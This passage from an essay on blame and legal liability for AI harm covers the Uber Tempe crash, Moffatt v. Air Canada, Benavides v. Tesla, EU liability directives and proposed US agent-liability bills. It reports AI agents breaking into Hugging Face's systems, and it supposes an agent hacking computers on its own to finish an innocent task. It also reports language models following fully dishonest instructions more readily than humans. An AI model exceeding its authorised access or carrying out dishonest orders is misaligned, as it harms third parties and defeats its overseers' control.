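By the standards of meaningful human control, the test was badly designed. The software failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond properly to a highly relevant fact, the presence of a person in the road. The knowledge that tracing requires was probably split between the engineers and the driver. The engineers could have known that the software waited for a second and ignored pedestrians in some places, but the plan relied on the driver to make up for this. Vasquez knew that her job was to prevent a crash, but she probably didn't know how much the car depended on her.

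Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly, because she had some control. She could have kept her eyes on the road, and she had no good excuse for looking away for so long. But people who watch a reliable machine for hours tend to lose concentration, and Uber could have foreseen this. It had more control than she did over whether a lapse in attention would kill someone. So Vasquez and Uber were both to blame, but a court punished only Vasquez.

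### Whom people blame and who deserves it

Blame is a reaction that researchers can measure. Whether someone is blameworthy depends on what she could control, what she knew or should have known, and whether she has an excuse. People often misjudge this, and may blame an overseer who could do nothing or overlook a manager who could have prevented the harm.

Edmond Awad and colleagues studied people's reactions to crashes much like the one in Tempe (*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, 2020). They described cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had two "drivers", one who drove and one who could step in, and the researchers varied which was a human and which was a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed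 the machine less.

Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries would be risky. Their participants judged short, imaginary stories rather than hearing days of evidence, as a real jury would. Still, people seem to give less weight to a machine's mistake when a human is available to blame, as Elish's theory would predict.

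People blame AI systems when they consider the systems on their own. In a 2021 study of bail decisions, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments, each with 200 participants, on eight kinds of responsibility. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human who had done the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they were more inclined to assign future duties and obligations to the human.

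That combination makes sense because people apparently react to a bad decision in much the same way whoever or whatever made it, but want a person to be responsible for looking after defendants from now on. In another 2021 study, with 3,559 participants, Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated systems even though they attributed no mental states to them and didn't think punishment would deter the systems or give them what they deserved. This is some evidence for Danaher's prediction that people will want retribution where there is no suitable target, though it doesn't show whether a suitable target exists.

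AI can also help people do wrong while feeling less responsible. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people rolled a die and earned more money if they reported a higher number. When they reported the number themselves, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and when they only had to set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 84% asked for some dishonesty. People who had to write explicit rules for the machine cheated much less.

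Cheating increased when people could get a machine to lie without telling it to. Someone who sets the goal to "profit" can tell herself that she never asked for a false report, but she can easily foresee one. She is like the adult in Nyholm's example who tells a child only that he wants sweets and has no money, then sends the child into a shop. Other people may be less likely to blame her because her instruction was vague, but she is no less blameworthy.

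Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for human helpers and for language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to follow fully dishonest instructions. Warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Companies have since replaced the models in the study, so the rates may have changed. The result still matters for oversight because an organisation loses a safeguard when it replaces people who might refuse a dishonest order with a program that complies.

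### Treating blame as information

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion piece in *PNAS*, argue that people's complaints about an AI system can help to show where an organisation has failed, even though the system isn't a moral agent. They agree that the system can't be responsible, and that blaming it may shield the people who are. But they think that dismissing the complaints as confused wastes useful evidence, and they sort them into three types.

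- Ignorance: people say that they don't know how the system works or that it "just did it". This suggests that the organisation should explain the system better.
- Diminished control: people say that it ignored them or that they couldn't change its decision. This suggests that the organisation has given the system too much authority.
- Condemnation: people say that it did something that should never happen. This suggests that its design or use has violated a moral standard, and that a technical repair may not be enough.

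Their main example is a 2023 lawsuit by the families of deceased patients against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The families say that the program nH Predict led the company to refuse care that doctors had approved, that the company knew 90% of the program's decisions were wrong, and that it counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision.

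The 90% figure is based on how often appeals succeeded. If very few patients appeal, and those with the strongest cases are more likely to, the error rate among all refusals could be much lower. The company's defence also needs checking, because human reviewers may have made every decision and still followed the program nearly every time, which is the situation Green warned about. Records of how often they overruled it, and what happened to them when they did, would be better evidence than their job titles.

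Killoran and Park's proposal is promising, but they don't test whether the three types of complaint lead investigators to the right failures. If people blame a machine less whenever a human has also made a mistake, as the experiments suggest, the number of complaints about the machine is a poor guide to how badly it failed. After the Tempe crash, someone who only counted complaints might have learned a lot about the driver's phone but missed the one-second delay.

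The content of complaints is probably more useful than their number. If patients keep saying that nobody could change a decision, the insurer can give its reviewers some refusals it knows are wrong and see how many they reverse. If they reverse hardly any, the insurer should find out whether they missed the errors or weren't free to correct them before it blames any reviewer.

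## How the law assigns liability for AI harm to people and companies

If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a patient's care, a court can order it to compensate her family without deciding whether any of its reviewers was to blame. Courts mostly handle harm from AI with rules that are much older than AI. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, but that plenty of general law already applies to them. Nobody can sue an AI system itself, so these rules all place liability on a person or a company. They differ in what the injured person has to prove, and an opaque AI system makes some things much harder to prove than others.

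### Negligence

Suppose a patient takes a dangerous dose of a medicine because a chatbot told her it was safe. To win a negligence claim, she has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that the injury is of a kind the law compensates.

The patient can easily prove her injury, but she may find it harder to prove carelessness and causation. Courts often judge care by what sensible people in the same trade do, and developers have few settled practices for systems that are only a year or two old. She must also show that some precaution the company left out would have prevented the bad answer. If she asks the chatbot the same question again, sampling may produce a safe answer, and the records of the first exchange belong to the company. Foreseeability is easier to prove, because courts generally ask only whether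 the company could have foreseen this kind of harm, not her particular case.

In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a formula for reasonable care. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while nobody was aboard, and he had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. He reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the accident without it, and $L$ is the loss if the accident happens.

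In this invented example, a chatbot gives 30 dangerous answers a day, or 10,950 a year. One in 500 of them poisons someone, and each poisoning costs $200,000, so the expected loss is about $4.4 million a year. A second program that checked every answer would cost $2 million a year and catch half of the dangerous ones. It would prevent about $2.2 million of harm, more than it costs, so the company is negligent if it doesn't use the program. But if only one dangerous answer in 1,000 poisons someone, the program would prevent about $1.1 million of harm, less than it costs, and the company can reasonably leave it out.

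The verdict therefore depends on a number that the patient can't find out and the company may never have measured. The burden also includes more than money, because if the second program blocked many good answers too, some patients would go without advice they needed. Judges seldom give juries the formula and usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done, but it explains why a careful developer can win. If she took every precaution whose burden was smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent, she wasn't negligent, and the poisoned patient gets nothing from her under this rule.

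### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known negligence case about a chatbot began when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after the journey. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but the airline refused the claim.

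Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The blog barnoldlaw (2024) reproduces the tribunal's reasons. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

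Even with that argument rejected, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal accepted all of this and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability* gives the award as $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

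Hedley (2024) cautioned other academic lawyers, in the note *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, that the case was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. That seems fair, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. The case therefore gives little help in judging a company that could show months of careful testing.

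### Product liability

Under product liability, the patient would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. American law recognises three kinds of defect: a mistake in making one item, a bad design, and an inadequate warning. The first rarely helps a claim against a chatbot, since every customer gets the same model, so the argument is usually about the design or the warnings.

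For a design defect, many American courts expect the injured person to describe a reasonable, safer alternative design. This brings back much of Hand's weighing of costs and benefits, so strict liability for designs is less strict than its name suggests. A safer alternative is also hard to describe for a language model. An engineer can point to a missing guard on a saw, but the patient's expert would have to show that different training data or another filter would have prevented the bad answer without making the chatbot worse in other ways.

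A plaintiff might have to argue that a chatbot is a product, because courts have often treated software as a service or as information. That is changing. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Product liability produced the largest award among the cases discussed here. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

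Tesla blamed McGee for the crash. He wasn't a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault. It found him 67% responsible, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), and Tesla 33% responsible, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The jury valued the total losses at $129 million.

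| | Benavides's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the losses | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | Shared | Shared | $200 million |
| Tesla's bill | | | $242.6 million |

McGee's share reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds, but it didn't reduce the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the total.

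The result would have been very different if McGee had been the one hurt. Marquette University Law School points out that in most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. Drivers are the victims in most fatal Autopilot crashes. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over such a crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

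In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the $243 million verdict against Tesla, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla appealed, and the victims' side argues that the jury heard enough evidence that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled the driver, McGee, about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the appeal court to throw out the award, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

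The jury held both a careless driver and the company behind the car responsible for the same death, which no criminal court did after the Uber crash in Tempe. One verdict can't show that juries will usually do this, but it is evidence against the fear that they will overlook a machine's faults whenever they can blame a human.

### The European directives

The European Union's new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product's safety. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce after the sale.

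The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that they are at least likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

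A manufacturer escapes liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence matters a great deal for AI and is close to Matthias's excuse that a learning machine did something unforeseeable. A developer may argue that no known test would have revealed a particular failure. The claimant can answer that everyone in the field knew such systems fail in unexpected ways, so the defect was the lack of protection against such failures. Courts will have to decide which description of the defect to use.

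The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so neither Moffatt nor a woman wrongly rejected by a hiring program could claim under it.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped such people bring claims based on fault. If they showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced what the AI system did, a court could have presumed that one caused the other. The directive would also have provided access to evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. People who suffer discrimination or financial loss must therefore rely on national law, which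 varies from country to country.

### Employers, agents and software

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it trained and supervised them well. The injured person has to prove that the employee acted wrongfully, for example by being careless, and did so in the course of that work.

A company can't avoid liability for what its software does merely by calling the software an independent worker. The law firm Dickinson Wright cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. Similarly, under a uniform act that nearly every state has adopted, a company can be bound by a contract that its software made, even if no human reviewed it. If purchasing software orders 10,000 chairs instead of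 100, the company will probably have to resolve the mistake with the seller as though an employee had placed the order.

But treating software as an instrument can also hurt victims. If a pharmacist's assistant carelessly hands out the wrong dose, the pharmacy pays, even if it trained the assistant well. If a program makes the same error, the program isn't legally careless, because only a person can be. The patient may have to show that the pharmacy was itself at fault for choosing the program or failing to check it. A business that replaced its staff with software might then owe less for the same mistakes. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, has proposed making companies vicariously liable for algorithms that they control and benefit from.

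In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court applied the word "agent" to the company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening tools. He was rejected each time, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after he applied. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

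Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated against anyone. The case matters because the disparate impact claims don't depend on what anyone intended. Mobley has to show that the screening disproportionately excluded a protected group, and the defendant may then try to justify it. This approach suits AI well because statistics on who was rejected can be good evidence even if nobody can explain any single rejection, though plaintiffs still need access to those statistics.

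### Crimes that nobody intended

A serious crime usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act. The prosecution may have to prove that the defendant intended the result, knew it would happen, or consciously ignored a serious risk (recklessness). For some crimes, gross carelessness is enough.

A person who tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers is as guilty as if they had used any other tool. Liability is harder to assign when an agent breaks in on its own because that is the quickest way to finish an innocent task. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, but the user didn't intend the break-in and may not have known about it. American courts can convict a company for its employees' crimes, but they normally do so by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company,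 and in this case there may be no employee who had the required intent.

After agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued the company under California's computer crime statute, which also allows civil claims. OpenAI is fighting the suit. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The law firm Dickinson Wright expects intent to be a difficulty in cases about rogue agents, because hacking laws were written for humans who meant to break in.

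Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would change what prosecutors must prove. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its two main rules.

- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
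- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

The federal attorney general and those of the states could also ask courts to stop a company from committing such offences.

The operator's rule is puzzling, because an agent that legally has no state of mind can't consciously ignore a risk. Hawley describes the aim more clearly in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, saying that users would be liable when they deploy an agent "in a reckless way". The developer's rule is a bigger change. "Had reason to know" is a standard of carelessness, so a developer could commit a crime without realising there was a danger. George Sher, who thinks people can be to blame for things they never noticed, might accept that standard, but Michael Zimmerman would probably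 object to punishing anyone under it.

Liability would depend largely on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A court could hardly require a human to approve every step, but it might require automatic monitors and firm limits on what an agent can access.

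The bill isn't law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among the proposals in mid-November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. An earlier bill from Senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide, according to Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

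### Laws against blaming the machine

California has gone further than Congress. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted by itself, but it expressly lets them present other defences, evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. If a patient is poisoned by following a chatbot's answer, the developer can still try to show that nobody could have foreseen the answer, or that the patient used deceptive prompts to get it. The patient still has to prove negligence or a defect. The law therefore rules out the bad argument that a system is autonomous in the philosopher's sense because it is autonomous in the engineer's sense, but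 it doesn't make careful developers liable.

Other states have addressed the same worry by denying AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Idaho did so in 2022 in a statute that also covers animals and "environmental elements" such as rivers. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in an AI system.

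These laws changed little in practice, since no American court had recognised an AI system as a person. It may also be possible to avoid them. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued since 2014 that someone could set up a limited liability company whose operating agreement requires it to act on a program's output, and then leave the company with no human members. The company would be the legal person, and the program would control it. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, but a statute that only denies personhood to the program doesn't clearly prevent it.

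### Contracts that move the bill

Many companies buy the AI agents they use from another company, and the contract between them may determine which one bears a loss the agent causes. According to Dickinson Wright, the updated terms of one of the biggest developers make a business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Such a term binds only the parties to the contract. Suppose a removal company's AI agent deletes a client's records because of a flaw in the underlying model. The client never agreed to the developer's terms, so she can sue both the removal company and the developer, if she can prove a claim against the developer. But if she sues only the removal company, the term may stop the company from recovering what it pays her from the developer, even though only the developer could have fixed the flaw.

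A contract like this puts the cost on a business that can choose when to use the agent and what to let it do. That is useful if the business has been careless with permissions but much less useful if the model is at fault, and a small firm has little chance of negotiating a better deal. The new European directive doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill (*S. 2937*, 2025), includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

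### Strict liability, insurance and dogs

Some lawyers want developers or operators to pay for any harm their AI does, whether or not they took proper care. This rule, called strict liability, already applies to blasting with explosives. The economist Steven Shavell gave a general reason for such rules in 1980. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that remain, so it has no reason to consider doing less of the activity. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. The company with the medicines chatbot would then have a reason to stop answering questions about the most dangerous drugs, even if each answer met the standard of care.

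Strict liability may also discourage useful systems. A chatbot whose advice poisons 20 people but keeps 200 others from poisoning themselves does far more good than harm, yet its maker would have to pay for the 20 poisonings and would earn nothing for preventing most of the other 200.

Strict liability also doesn't help if the company can't pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil pointed out in 2024 that no company could compensate people for a catastrophe, so the threat of liability deters companies too little. He proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident nearly became a catastrophe. For example, if a $1 million accident had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected loss was about $100 million, and a court could base the damages on that figure. But the court would have to estimate the 1% from very little evidence, and American courts are wary of punitive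 damages many times larger than the actual loss.

Compulsory insurance deals more directly with companies that can't pay, at least for ordinary accidents. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first, so the victim doesn't have to understand the software. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury, but the Commission never proposed such a law.

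An insurer can also make a company safer by charging it more if it leaves out a precaution. But the insurer needs to know how often accidents happen, and a new model has no accident record. Copies of one model may also all fail on the same day, whereas different drivers' crashes are mostly unrelated.

In 2010 Richard Kelley and colleagues suggested another approach, in which the law could treat some robots as it treats animals. Dogs can act on their own, and nobody thinks they are to blame for the harm they do, but the law holds their owners liable. Under the traditional common law rule, an owner is strictly liable if she knew that her dog was dangerous, for instance because it had bitten someone before. Many American states now hold owners liable even for a dog's first bite.

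The traditional rule would fit a case in which a developer's tests had shown that a model could hack into other people's computers. But because liability under that rule depends on knowledge, it would also reward developers for not testing. The stricter modern rule avoids that problem. The comparison with dogs is weaker on the question of who the owner is. A dog usually lives with the person who trained it or at least controls it, whereas one company may train a model, another turn it into an agent and a third give it the passwords. A developer also learns more from a model's first failure than an owner learns from a dog's first bite, because a failure for one customer reveals something about every copy of the model.

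### Making the system a legal person

The opposite approach is to give an AI system a limited kind of legal personhood, so that victims can sue it. A company is already a legal person, though it has no body or feelings. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The system might hold a fund or an insurance policy to pay for this. A system wouldn't have to be a moral agent to have this status, just as a company doesn't have to be one to be registered.

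Joanna Bryson, Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in the same year that people would use such artificial persons to avoid liability. Suppose a courier firm registers each of its 200 delivery robots as a legal person with $50,000 in the bank. One of them knocks down a cyclist who needs $2 million of care. She can collect only $50,000 from the robot, while the firm keeps what the other 199 earn. Liability can't deter the robot either, since it doesn't care about losing money.

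A defender of legal personhood for robots can reply that lawmakers could require each robot to carry $2 million of insurance, or let courts pursue the firm when the robot can't pay, as courts sometimes pursue the people behind an ordinary company when they abuse it. The insurance and the firm would then protect the cyclist, but they could do so without the robot being a person. In its 2020 proposal, the European Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

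### What naming a liable party settles

A legislature can always assign the duty to pay for harm without finding out who was careless, because it can attach that duty to a role, such as manufacturer, owner or insurer. Someone nearly always fills the role, and if no one does, a public fund can pay. The United States compensates people injured by certain vaccines from a small tax on each dose, even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong. A similar fund could pay for harm that no reasonable test of an AI system would have prevented.

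This can close a gap in compensation, but it leaves open Matthias's question of who could fairly be blamed. In the second version of Daniel's case, everyone took proper care, and the case would be no different morally if the court system's insurer paid him.

People can also be to blame without being liable. Suppose two developers skip the same safety test for the same bad reason. One chatbot's advice poisons a patient and the other's, by luck, doesn't. Only the first developer's company has to pay damages, though both developers took the same unjustified risk.

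A company can pay for harm without explaining it. Jalopnik, citing the news site Electrek, reports that Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits since the 2025 verdict. A settlement can get money to a family years sooner than a trial and appeal would. But companies often settle without admitting fault, and then no witness has to explain in court why the car didn't stop.
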